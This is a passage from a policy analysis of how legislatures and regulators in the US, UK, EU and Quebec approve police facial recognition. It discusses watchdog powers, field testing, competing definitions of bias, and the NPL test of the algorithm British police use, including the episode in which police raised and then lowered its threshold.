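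The New Orleans police did not buy the cameras, so there was no purchase for the council to approve. Oakland's ordinance partly addresses this problem by requiring approval for agreements to use an outside organisation's surveillance equipment or the information it produces. But Bolts described the New Orleans arrangement as informal, and a rule about agreements might not cover an unwritten one. It would be safer to require approval whenever police regularly act on a facial recognition system's output, whoever owns the system.

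The council also did not control the watchlist, which the ACLU described as secretive and privately maintained. Even if the council had approved live alerts for violent crimes, it would have needed a way to find out whom Project NOLA had put on the list and why.

Police reports to the council did not expose the practice either. Police are unlikely to correct their own omissions, so a council needs somebody who can inspect phones, contracts and alert records, as journalists did in New Orleans.

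After the exposure, Kirkpatrick asked the council to loosen the rules. The council considered an ordinance to authorise the live system but put off its decision in September 2025. As in 2022, the practice it was considering had already been running for years. Still, because the existing ordinance set out what the council allowed, the Post could compare the alerts with a rule, and Kirkpatrick had a reason to pause them.

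### England and Wales: from a court ruling to a promised law

In Britain, a court identified a gap that Parliament had left in the law. South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff on 21 December 2017 and 27 March 2018, and a resident, Ed Bridges, challenged the scans in court. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously ruled for him on three of five grounds.

The main problem was that the force had too much discretion. Data protection law, a national code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies all applied, but none gave clear guidance on whom the force could put on a watchlist or where it could use the cameras, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2022). Etherton, Sharp and Singh (2020), in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors*, called these the "who question" and the "where question". The policies required a proper law enforcement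 purpose, which is a very low bar for a police force. The judges also faulted the force's data protection assessment and its failure to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex. A lower court had excused this failure because nobody had suggested in 2017 that the software might discriminate.

Bridges lost his argument on proportionality. The judges thought that the scans had affected him only slightly, and that this effect did not carry more weight because many other people were scanned too. That may be a sensible way to decide one man's claim, but a parliament can consider everyone together and decide that small intrusions into millions of lives add up to a serious one.

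The ruling also did not require Parliament to answer the two questions. Clearer guidance could narrow individual officers' discretion, and the College of Policing published national guidance in 2022. Police therefore addressed much of the criticism themselves and expanded their use of live facial recognition without a parliamentary vote.

On 4 December 2025 the government opened its consultation on a specific law for facial recognition. In the Home Office's statement to Parliament, *Consultation on a new legal framework*, ministers said they wanted a framework that would enable use "at significantly greater scale". So the government had largely decided to expand the technology and was asking how to do so safely.

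The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. The Home Office received 1,261 responses online and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In May the government promised to legislate through a Police Reform Bill. Digital rights groups wrote jointly to the Home Office in June, setting out the minimum protections they wanted, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported. In July a minister told the House of Lords that the law would cover all aspects of facial recognition, according to Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism*.

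The government published its response to the consultation on 4 November 2026. It plans to give the police specific powers and obligations, with a statutory code of practice and a new watchdog. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plans, but asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code. On 17 November the commissioner was still waiting for the government to introduce the bill. On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including how to keep its use proportionate. The committee will take written evidence until 3 February (*New inquiry*, 2026), so its conclusions could come too late to influence the bill's first draft.

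In January 2026 the Green MP Siân Berry asked whether the law would leave the Border Force, local councils and private companies in a "wild west" (Parallel Parliament, *Police Reform White Paper Debate*, 2026). The government now intends the law to cover other public bodies in England and Wales when they use facial recognition for law enforcement or some kinds of safeguarding. Businesses that use it against crime will get a separate code, but the government has not explained how the code will be enforced.

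Facial recognition will be a small part of a large UK bill. It would also create a National Police Service and abolish Police and Crime Commissioners, according to the government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026). An MP who strongly supports the new police service but dislikes the rules on facial recognition can propose amendments, but will probably still vote for the whole bill. Oakland's city council, by contrast, votes on each technology separately.

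Police and Crime Commissioners are the elected officials who hold most local forces to account. The government promises to replace this arrangement, in which few voters take much interest. England and Wales have no procedure like Oakland's, and the bill would be a natural place to create one. Parliament could set national limits and let an elected local body decide whether its police may use live cameras within them. Rules would then differ between neighbouring areas, as they do between American cities, and a suspect could cross the boundary to avoid the cameras, but the people deciding would be much closer to the people being scanned.

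### What a survey of 3,920 people can contribute

Consultations mostly attract people who already care about the subject. The Home Office accepted that the responses did not represent public opinion, but in its November announcement it cited the consultation as evidence of strong support for facial recognition and of a need for stronger safeguards.

The Home Office's survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales is a better guide. It used a nationally representative sample and asked how acceptable people found different uses, what they knew and what worried them. Asking about each use is important because a general question about police facial recognition combines uses that people may judge very differently. Someone may want police to scan a railway station for a kidnapped child but object to scanning it for people with unpaid fines. Lawmakers can't tell from a single overall figure for support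 which of these uses the public has accepted.

A simple random sample of this size has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way, which is precise enough for comparisons such as support for searches in murder cases versus theft cases. Estimates for small groups are much less precise. If 4% of the sample were Black, roughly their share of the population, there would be about 157 Black respondents and a margin of error of nearly 8 points. The government also held separate discussions with under-represented groups, which makes sense because some of them may have more contact with the police and more to lose from a bad rule.

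Even a perfect survey would not replace a legislative vote, because respondents usually judge one use of facial recognition at a time and don't have to pay for it, explain it to a neighbour who was wrongly stopped, or reconcile it with their other answers. Legislators have to do at least some of this. Surveys are most useful for testing the claims that ministers and campaigners freely make about what the public wants.

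### A vote on each technology, or a power to add more

The government wants a law that will also work for future technologies. Parliament could vote on each new technology, or it could pass broad rules and let ministers or a regulator decide what the rules allow.

The case for delegation is partly practical. Parliament legislates slowly, and a law that covers only facial recognition would miss software that recognises people by how they walk. For this reason, JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, recommended a technology-neutral law for any tool that identifies, monitors, profiles or draws inferences about people for law enforcement. It would apply to every public body that enforces the law, including the tax authority.

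Parliament scrutinises regulations that ministers make under an Act much less closely than the Act itself. MPs can amend a bill line by line, but Parliament can usually only accept or reject regulations, and the House of Commons almost never rejects any. A power to add technologies by regulation could therefore look like parliamentary approval while leaving the choice almost entirely to ministers. The commissioner considers it essential that Parliament should be able to add technologies, but how much control this would give Parliament depends largely on the procedure used.

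Broad wording suits safeguards but not permissions. If the duty to test for bias covers every tool that identifies people, police cannot avoid it by buying a new one. But if the permission to scan crowds is equally broad, they can start using the new tool without a vote. Parliament could prevent this by applying the safeguards to all such tools from the start, but permitting only the uses that the Act names. Police would then need a new vote to infer people's emotions from their faces, even if they already had permission to identify them.

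Requiring lawmakers to approve new systems would sometimes delay a useful tool and cause arguments about what counts as new. Putting facial recognition on a drone changes how many people police can scan and how easily anyone can avoid the camera, even though the software does the same thing. In such cases, how much the change affects the public seems a better reason for a vote than whether the software is new.

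Technical details, such as the similarity score that triggers an alert, are easier to delegate. Scores differ between suppliers, so Parliament should not set the same score for every system. But the trade-off between false alerts and missed suspects is partly political, so Parliament could set the highest acceptable rate of false alerts and leave a regulator to work out which score achieves it for each system.

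### Approving what is already in use

When Parliament votes on live facial recognition, police will already own the vans that use it. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number available to forces in England and Wales. If Parliament refused permission, police would have to stop using the vans, and ministers would have to explain why, after crediting them with hundreds of arrests. Most people who would benefit from a refusal don't know that a camera has scanned them, so they are unlikely to campaign for one.

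Oakland's procedure requires police to persuade the council that they need a tool before they use it. If police start using a tool without approval, its critics have to persuade lawmakers to take it away, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. This happened twice in New Orleans in about three years. The habit is dangerous because police may learn that they can get permission fastest by using a tool before it is approved.

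Voting late has some advantages. Parliament has far more evidence than it would have had in 2016, and it can still control what has not happened yet, such as routine use on drones and body cameras.

The vote will be little more than a formality if police have to change little when the law takes effect. Under the planned law, officers would have to believe that wanted people could be in the area. Read strictly, that requirement might not justify looking for sex offenders who are obeying the rules, as police did at the Notting Hill Carnival. Parliament could give police a separate power to check on such offenders, or it could end the practice. It could also define "wanted" loosely enough to cover every existing watchlist, which would approve what police already do.

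An expiry date would also help here. Parliament could permit existing uses for, say, two years and then require a new vote based on independent evidence, though police would depend on the cameras even more by then.

Scotland has kept more freedom than England and Wales to refuse police facial recognition. Its government intends to make sure that police use is lawful before any deployments begin, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). Scottish lawmakers can first study several years of English and Welsh results, and if they find them unconvincing, they will have no vans to withdraw from service.

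## Approval by regulators

Even after a parliament permits live facial recognition, somebody has to decide whether a particular supplier's software works well enough to use on a crowd. Few MPs could test it, and the police force that wants to buy it isn't a neutral judge. A regulator could do the job, but some regulators can block a product from sale while others can only give advice. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, reported that the ICO had called on police forces already using the technology to follow its recommendations.

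### What happens when a regulator is silent

A regulator's strength depends mostly on who has to prove the case and what happens if the regulator does nothing. The second factor matters because regulators are often short of staff.

| Power | Who has to prove what | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before use | The applicant must show that the system deserves permission | Nobody may use the system |
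| Certificate against a standard | The supplier must show that the system meets the standard | Nobody may use the system, unless suppliers can certify themselves |
| Impact assessment | The user must justify the system, often only to itself | The user may start |
| Notice or filing before use | The user must describe the system, and the regulator must find grounds to object | The user may start when the notice period ends |
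| Order to change or stop | The regulator must show a breach | Use continues |
| Court order to stop | The regulator must persuade a judge | Use continues |

Licensing, the usual approach to medicines, protects the public when the regulator is slow, but it also delays good products. Certification is more predictable because the supplier knows the standard in advance. However, somebody has to write the standard first, and a certifier can't reject a system that meets it just because they object to the system's purpose.

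An impact assessment can be a weak check. Under British data protection law, a police force must assess a risky use of personal data before starting it. The force has to consult the ICO only if its own assessment finds that a high risk would remain without further safeguards, so a force that believes it has dealt with the risks doesn't have to ask. If the ICO thinks the plan would break the law, it normally has six weeks to give written advice. Outsiders might not read the assessment closely until there is a lawsuit. The Court of Appeal found fault with South Wales Police's assessment more than two years after the scans.

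Orders can be forceful, but disputes over a regulator's jurisdiction can delay them for years. In 2022 the ICO issued an enforcement notice against Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of photographs from the internet for its face search engine. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction over the company, and a higher tribunal ruled in 2025 that it did. An order still has an advantage over an injunction, because the user has to obey it or appeal, whereas a regulator seeking an injunction has to win in court first.

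### The watchdog planned for England and Wales

The watchdog that the Home Office announced in November 2026 would advise on standards, scrutinise police use and make recommendations to ministers about new technologies and risks. Police would have to follow a statutory code of practice. If a force did not comply, the watchdog could, in extreme cases, ask a court for an injunction to stop the force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the watchdog will take over and expand existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

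The watchdog, as announced, would act against non-compliance but would not approve systems in advance. The Home Office's 2025 consultation had listed 12 possible powers for the new body, but not licensing. The closest was a power to decide which new technologies, or new uses of old ones, to add to the legal framework. By November, this had apparently been reduced to making recommendations. The Police Reform Bill could still give the watchdog more power, but ministers have not promised this.

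The government says that any technology the police use must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias, a requirement that comes close to approval before use. It already requires such tests for algorithms the Home Office funds, so the new rule would mainly affect forces that buy software with their own money. The Home Office has not explained who will set the pass mark, or whether a poor result would keep a system out of use. It has already tested a new algorithm for retrospective searches, which forces can adopt from 2027, possibly before the watchdog exists.

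Reserving injunctions for extreme cases also leaves ordinary cases without a suitable remedy. Suppose a force's watchlist includes 200 people whose photographs it should have deleted. A judge might consider an injunction excessive, and the force might ignore a letter. A compliance notice, which orders a force to fix a specific fault, would suit this case much better. The Forensic Science Regulator, which sets quality standards for forensic work in England and Wales, can already issue such notices when a force's work puts the criminal justice system at substantial risk. The Home Office included compliance notices in its list of 12 but did not mention them when it announced the watchdog.

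### Who decides whether an application works and is acceptable

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose office the new watchdog would probably absorb, had asked for considerably more in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026). He proposed making it an offence to use these technologies except as the law allows, which would put the burden on the user.

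Under Webster's plan, the regulator would demand more for riskier uses. For a low-risk use, an organisation would follow a code and accept audits. For a medium-risk use, it would also have to send the regulator evidence that the technology was scientifically valid. A high-risk use would need the regulator's permission, and the regulator would have to make sure somebody had evaluated the technology properly. Webster did not say which uses belong in each class, but scanning a crowd with live cameras seems an obvious candidate for high risk.

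Webster wanted the regulator to approve types of technology rather than individual systems. For example, a single approval might cover live facial recognition from drones for every police force and supplier. That would save a lot of work, but it would cover poor algorithms as well as good ones. Webster partly addressed this by suggesting that the regulator also commission evaluations of specific applications and possibly certify the high-risk ones.

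The government has adopted parts of this plan. Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed its response in November 2026, particularly the promise of compliance powers, but listed seven unanswered questions. They included how to measure necessity and proportionality, how national standards would emerge, and what meaningful oversight would look like in practice. The hardest was who would decide whether each application works and is acceptable.

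Saying that facial recognition software "works" could mean that it recognises faces accurately or that it helps the police. The software in the British Transport Police trial, which produced one false match and no arrests, might count as accurate but not as helpful. Testing laboratories can measure accuracy, but judging whether the software helps the police requires evidence about arrests, costs and alternatives, which the police mostly hold. The Home Affairs Committee will examine whether new police technologies deliver their intended benefits, but a committee of MPs can't do this for every product.

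Acceptability depends even more on the use. In the Home Office survey, 88% of respondents accepted live facial recognition against terrorist activity, but only 56% accepted it against antisocial behaviour. The same camera and software could serve both purposes, so certifying the product could not show whether a particular use is acceptable. Webster suggested giving affected communities a standing panel with real influence over the regulator. The panel would help the regulator notice objections that engineers might miss, although it would have no more of a mandate from voters than the regulator does.

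It would make sense for Parliament to decide which uses are acceptable and for the watchdog to decide which systems are good enough for those uses. The watchdog would need the power to refuse a system that fails. Each police force now decides both questions itself, within the general law, and might largely continue to do so under the announced plan until someone objected.

### The EU: when an outside body must take part

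The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. This assessment establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The high-risk category includes software that identifies people from a distance but excludes software that only verifies a claimed identity, such as a phone lock.

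For most high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as software that sorts job applications, the supplier carries out the assessment itself. The rules for biometric systems are stricter:

1. If European standards exist for all the relevant requirements and the supplier has followed them in full, it may choose between assessing itself and using an outside body.
2. If the standards don't exist, or the supplier has followed them only in part, an outside body must take part.
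3. When the outside route applies and the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisory authority takes the outside body's place. This is usually the data protection regulator.

The outside body examines the supplier's quality controls and technical documents, and can refuse a certificate. The supplier has to show that its product meets the requirements, and cannot sell it until the body issues the certificate. This protection weakens once a standard is published, because a supplier that follows the standard can certify itself. A company might therefore sell live facial recognition to the police without any outside examination beforehand.

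The Act also lets police start using an unassessed system in an urgent situation, such as an imminent threat to life, if they request permission during or immediately after the use. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system and discard the results. This seems a better compromise than exempting police from asking permission in emergencies.

Conformity assessment covers a facial recognition product and its stated purpose, but not the specific places where police will use it. The EU's legislators decided much of what is acceptable themselves. They prohibited most live use by police in public places and listed exceptions, and these limits apply even to certified systems.

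Suppliers do not yet have to follow these rules. The Act set the start date as August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to December 2027, partly because the standards were late.

### Quebec: 60 days' notice

Quebec requires more than Britain does, but it does not require a licence or other approval. A business or public body that wants to create a database of biometric characteristics must tell the province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, at least 60 days before putting the database into service. The regulator can set conditions, suspend or forbid the project, or order the owner to destroy the data.

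The grocery chain Metro notified Quebec's regulator that it planned to use facial recognition against shoplifters in some of its shops. In February 2025, after an investigation, the regulator forbade Metro to launch the project as planned because Metro did not intend to ask shoppers for their express consent. Quebec law requires that consent before anyone uses biometrics to verify or confirm a person's identity. The regulator acted before the system was in use and without needing a customer complaint, whereas Britain's ICO investigated Facewatch's system while shops were already using it.

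Requiring operators to notify the regulator before using a system puts little burden on harmless projects and gives the regulator a list of systems to inspect. The requirement fails if the regulator is too busy to read the notices, because systems then go into use as if they had been approved. A dishonest operator may never file a notice, but that is much easier to prove than a breach of privacy.

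Quebec's rule also covers businesses, which the British government plans to put under a separate code. Page argued in *Two Cameras, Two Rules* that police and private operators should meet consistent standards when they use live facial recognition in public spaces. Webster also warned against a two-tier system, noting that the police own very few of the cameras whose footage they use. If police rely on a shop's match, the quality of the shop's software affects whom they question.

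### Why a laboratory pass may not hold in the street

A licence or certificate is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and much of that evidence comes from laboratories. *How regulators can get facial recognition technology right*, a 2020 Brookings paper by four Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers, gives two reasons why results may change outside the laboratory.

One problem is that the conditions of use can differ from those of testing, which the researchers called domain shift. A supplier might develop and test its software on clear, well-lit portraits, but an officer might then use it on body camera footage filmed at night. Software tested mainly on one ethnic group may also be used on people from another.

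Results can also change with the institution using the system, which is called institutional shift. If two neighbouring police departments buy identical systems but one sets a higher threshold for a match, they may reach different conclusions about the same suspect. Staff may also trust the software too much, ignore it, or accept only the results that fit their suspicions. Better test photographs would not reveal these differences, because the software is the same in both departments.

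A regulator needs different remedies for changed conditions and changed institutions. For changed conditions, Brookings recommended letting users and outside evaluators test the software on their own images. They would withhold some of these images from the supplier so that it could not tune the software to them. For changed institutions, Brookings recommended experiments that compare the decisions people make with and without the software. A regulator could also write the threshold and the staff's procedures into the approval, so that a police force would need new approval to change either.

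Webster similarly wanted independent evaluations both before and during use, with real policing data and attention to weather, lighting and the choice of threshold. These tests need large numbers. If n people who are not on the watchlist walk past a camera and it produces no false alerts, then, assuming that each pass is independent, testers can find the highest false alert rate p that is still plausible by solving

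(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If testers scanned 3,000 people without a false alert, they could be 95% confident that the false alert rate was below one in 1,000, the College of Policing's ceiling. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 250,000, as London's Metropolitan Police report, they would need to scan about 750,000 people without a false alert. The Metropolitan Police scan that many in about three months, but a smaller force that scanned 5,000 people per deployment would need 150 deployments.

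Missed matches are harder to measure because testers have to put volunteers on a watchlist and have them walk past the camera. If the system detects 90 of 100 volunteers, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. Volunteers may also look at the camera more than a fugitive would.

A system can also perform better in the field than in the laboratory. London's police report far fewer false alerts than expected from the National Physical Laboratory's tests, though they now use a stricter threshold. A regulator who relied only on laboratory results might therefore reject a useful system or approve a bad one.

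Laboratory tests are still worth doing first because they are cheaper and can rule out poor algorithms before anyone uses them on the public. They can also improve how people use a system. According to the Home Office, the National Physical Laboratory's reports on retrospective searches led to changes in operators' training.

Approval should also lapse when the software changes. Brookings proposed periodic recertification, with notes from the supplier on what each new version changed and how it performed. Otherwise, an update could replace the algorithm the regulator tested while the certificate remained valid.

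### Independence, expertise and money

In England and Wales, the Home Office pays for facial recognition vans, arranges tests of the algorithms and publicises the arrests. It also intends to develop the police code in consultation with the regulator. Webster wanted the regulator to own and update the code, and wanted an Act of Parliament to set out the regulator's independence and powers. Liberty, in its consultation response, also asked for a truly independent and adequately resourced regulator. If the Home Office controlled the regulator's budget and appointments as well as the code, the regulator would find it harder to refuse approval for a project the Home Office favoured.

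Webster also wanted the regulator to encourage appropriate use of the technology. Clear advice could help a cautious force. But a regulator that has helped design a project may find it awkward to condemn it later, so different staff should probably advise on projects and judge them.

Independent evaluation is slow and expensive, and Webster warned that suppliers' own tests could take its place. The regulator could run the tests itself or license outside laboratories. Outside laboratories would bring expertise that a small public body might struggle to hire, but a supplier that could choose its laboratory would have a reason to look for a lenient one. The regulator could avoid this by assigning the laboratory and charging the supplier.

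Inspection also costs money. Webster suggested that police could audit themselves while the regulator checked a sample. If a force broke the rules in 5% of its deployments, an inspector who examined 20 at random would have a 64% chance of including at least one breach. Examining 60 would raise the chance to 95% but cost three times as much. The inspector would still have to recognise the breach from the force's records.

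The existing regulators do not fill these gaps. The Home Office names five bodies that oversee police facial recognition: Webster's office, the ICO, the police inspectorate, the equality commission and the police complaints body. Its proposed merger would combine Webster's office with the Forensic Science Regulator and leave the other four in place. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*, Webster's legal functions as biometrics commissioner in England and Wales do not include independent oversight of how police use images.

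Scotland's commissioner does have that role, under a statutory code that the Scottish Parliament approved in 2022, and can investigate complaints that the police are not following the code. In *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics*, the commissioner supported the planned merger in England and Wales and reported that the Scottish model "works exceptionally well". The commissioner was assessing their own office, however, and the code has not been tested on its most difficult case because Scottish police have not yet deployed live facial recognition.

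A regulator can also fail to act because nobody holds the post. Before Webster started in November 2025, the biometrics role had been vacant for just under a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. By law, only the commissioner could decide certain police applications to keep people's biometric data, so a considerable backlog built up. Webster therefore wants the law to let deputies take decisions. If police needed a licence for each new facial recognition system, a similar vacancy would delay every new system. Under the government's plan, police would keep using the cameras during a vacancy, but enforcement would stop.

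## Equal error rates as a condition of approval

A regulator that wants to block biased facial recognition software has to decide what counts as bias. It could require equal false positive rates, so that the software wrongly matches the same share of innocent people in each group. It could require equal miss rates, so that the software overlooks the same share of wanted people in each group. Or it could require equally reliable alerts, so that an alert is equally likely to be correct whichever group the flagged person belongs to.

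Equal false positive rates protect passers-by and people in police databases who had nothing to do with the crime. Equal miss rates matter most to victims, who want the police to find an offender whatever the offender looks like. Equal reliability helps officers, who would otherwise have reason to trust alerts about some groups less. A system can rarely meet all three standards at once.

### Why one threshold can produce unequal errors

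In an invented example, software scores how similar the faces in two photographs are. Photographs of two strangers score 0.30 on average if both are from group A and 0.35 if both are from group B, perhaps because the developers trained the software on fewer faces from group B and it is worse at telling them apart. Two photographs of the same person score 0.80 on average in both groups. In each case, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

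| Threshold | False positives per 10,000 comparisons, group A | False positives per 10,000 comparisons, group B | True matches missed, group A | True matches missed, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 for everyone | 14 | 62 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.65 for everyone | 2 | 14 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B | 14 | 14 | 2.3% | 6.7% |

With a single threshold of 0.60, the software applies the same rule to every score but still makes more than four times as many false matches in group B. Separate thresholds would equalise false matches, but the software would then miss about three times as large a share of group B's true matches. It would also have to classify everyone who passed the camera by ethnicity, which many people would find worse than the original problem.

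Equal error rates don't make alerts equally reliable either. Suppose 20,000 people from each group walk past a camera that detects 90% of wanted people and wrongly flags 1 in 5,000 of the rest. If 20 people in group A are wanted, the police get 18 true alerts and 4 false ones, so 82% are right. If only 5 people in group B are wanted, they get 4.5 true alerts on average and 4 false ones, so 53% are right. In general, if w is the share of a group that is wanted, d the share of those whom the system detects and r the share of alerts that are right, the false positive rate f must be

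f = d × w/(1 − w) × (1 − r)/r

If w differs between two groups while d and r are the same, f has to differ. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova made this argument about software that predicts reoffending in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). The exception is a system that never flags the wrong person, because f is then zero and r is 100% for both groups.

False positive rates seem the best place to start when deciding whether to approve a system. The reliability of alerts changes with every crowd, so a regulator can't assess it in advance. But equal rates alone are a poor condition, since a supplier could meet it by making more mistakes about white men. It would be better to set a single maximum false positive rate for every group, and then to look at false negatives.

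### Gender Shades and the American tests

Much of the public concern about biased face software goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three companies' software on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The software misidentified the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

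The software in that study classified faces as male or female. It did not compare two faces, so the results do not directly measure false matches, although people often cite them as if they did. The study's more lasting contribution was to examine sex and skin colour together, because an average for all women or for all dark-skinned people would have hidden the worst results.

For identity matching, the main evidence comes from NIST, the US standards agency, which continually tests suppliers' algorithms. In 2019 its researchers found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Some algorithms developed in China did not have the usual high rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September 2026 that different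 algorithms led the agency's latest verification results, but performance still varied between groups.

For the best-performing system of March 2025, the false positive rate among West African women over 65 was 358 times the rate among Eastern European men between 35 and 50, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. CaraComp attributes the result to research that the Federation of American Scientists covered. The figure compares two extreme groups, and a ratio is hard to interpret without the rates behind it. As a hypothetical example, if the system wrongly matched two of the men once in 30 million comparisons, it would wrongly match two of the women once in about 84,000. Neither rate would be a problem for somebody unlocking a phone. But a search for one of the women through a million photographs of others in her group would return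 about 12 strangers, while the equivalent search for a man would usually return none.

### The test of the algorithm that British police use

British police search the Police National Database with an algorithm from the supplier Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates it on 401 volunteers, a group of actors, extras and police cadets aged 12 to 76. The testers had custody-style portraits of each volunteer, smartphone pictures like those an officer might take in the street, camera snapshots and selfies. They mixed the portraits with about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnicity (Asian, Black or White).

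The testers then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose portrait they had left out. With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person at the top of the list in all but three of the first set, but it also returned somebody whenever the right person was absent. The testers therefore had to measure both missed matches and false matches at several thresholds.

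| Person in the search image | Wrong candidate returned, threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Right person missed, threshold 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
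| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 8.1% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm returned no wrong candidates for any group. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black people is misleading because it averages a high rate for women with a very low one for men. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

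Whether a higher threshold makes the algorithm fairer depends on the measure. When the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80, the rate for Black women went from about 5 times the rate for White women to about 100 times, but the gap between the two rates shrank from 57 percentage points to 10. The gap seems the better guide, because it is closer to the number of extra people whom a search wrongly exposes to suspicion. The factor of 100 is also very uncertain, because it comes from dividing by a rate for White women that is almost zero.

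Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the inequality in false positives but creates one in misses. The algorithm then failed to find 13% of Black people, 9% of White people and 2% of Asian people. A miss may benefit a suspect at the victim's expense, and police also use these searches to identify missing people and the dead.

In a retrospective search, a false positive harms somebody in the database, who becomes a possible suspect, rather than the person in the search image, whom the police are already trying to identify. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the image, so the rates in the table are a rough guide to who bears the risk.

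The test probably overstates the algorithm's accuracy. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp. The national database also holds about 19 million custody images, more than 100 times as many as the test used, so there are far more chances of a lookalike. The test's strength is that all groups were photographed in the same conditions, so the differences between them are hard to attribute to bad lighting.

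### Police raised the threshold and then lowered it

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to documents obtained by the journalists Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates forces nationally, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14% at the higher threshold.

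The documents describe the loss as a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", which would be true if the missing leads had been the right people. The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show whether they were, because a possible match can be wrong. If the images police search with gave the same results as the laboratory's at 0.90, the stricter setting would have returned no wrong candidates and found 92% of the people who were in the database. In that case, only about 15% of searches would have been for somebody in the database, and nearly three-quarters of the searches that returned a possible match at the old setting would have produced only wrong people.

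The stricter setting may instead have thrown out many correct matches, because a blurred still from a shop camera scores lower than a selfie. Police could have tested this by checking which leads from a few hundred searches before the change had turned out to be right, but the published extracts mention no such check.

There is a respectable case for the lower threshold. A retrospective search is meant to give a trained operator a list to examine, and a detective with a poor image of a rapist may reasonably prefer ten doubtful candidates to none. According to the documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. POST has since linked retrospective software to one in January 2026, and nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a wrong match.

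But the forces that wanted more leads got them, while people in the database, disproportionately Black and Asian women, bore the added risk and had no say. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. The ICO learned about the problem only in late November 2025, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Two police and crime commissioners, writing for their association, the APCC, concluded that forces had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

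The episode is good evidence that police should not make the final decision on the threshold. They know best how much a lost lead harms an investigation, and a regulator should hear from them, but the regulator should also examine the error rates for each group and publish its reasons. A force that wanted a lower threshold for one serious crime could request it separately.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test puts the chance of finding a person who is in the database at over 99% at the operational setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the laboratory's results. At those thresholds, between 10% and 72% of searches with a Black woman's image returned a wrong candidate. The Home Office describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".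 In the year to March 2026, police ran 291,341 retrospective searches and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to police inspectorate figures reported by CaraComp.

The laboratory's 2023 test of the live facial recognition system that police in London and South Wales use found no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above, according to MCTD, a technology research centre at Cambridge. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported that at 0.58 and 0.56 the system produced significantly more false positives for Black people. Lowering the threshold by 0.02 can therefore introduce a significant imbalance. South Wales Police requires "a full rationale" before anyone goes below 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, but that is the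 force's own policy.

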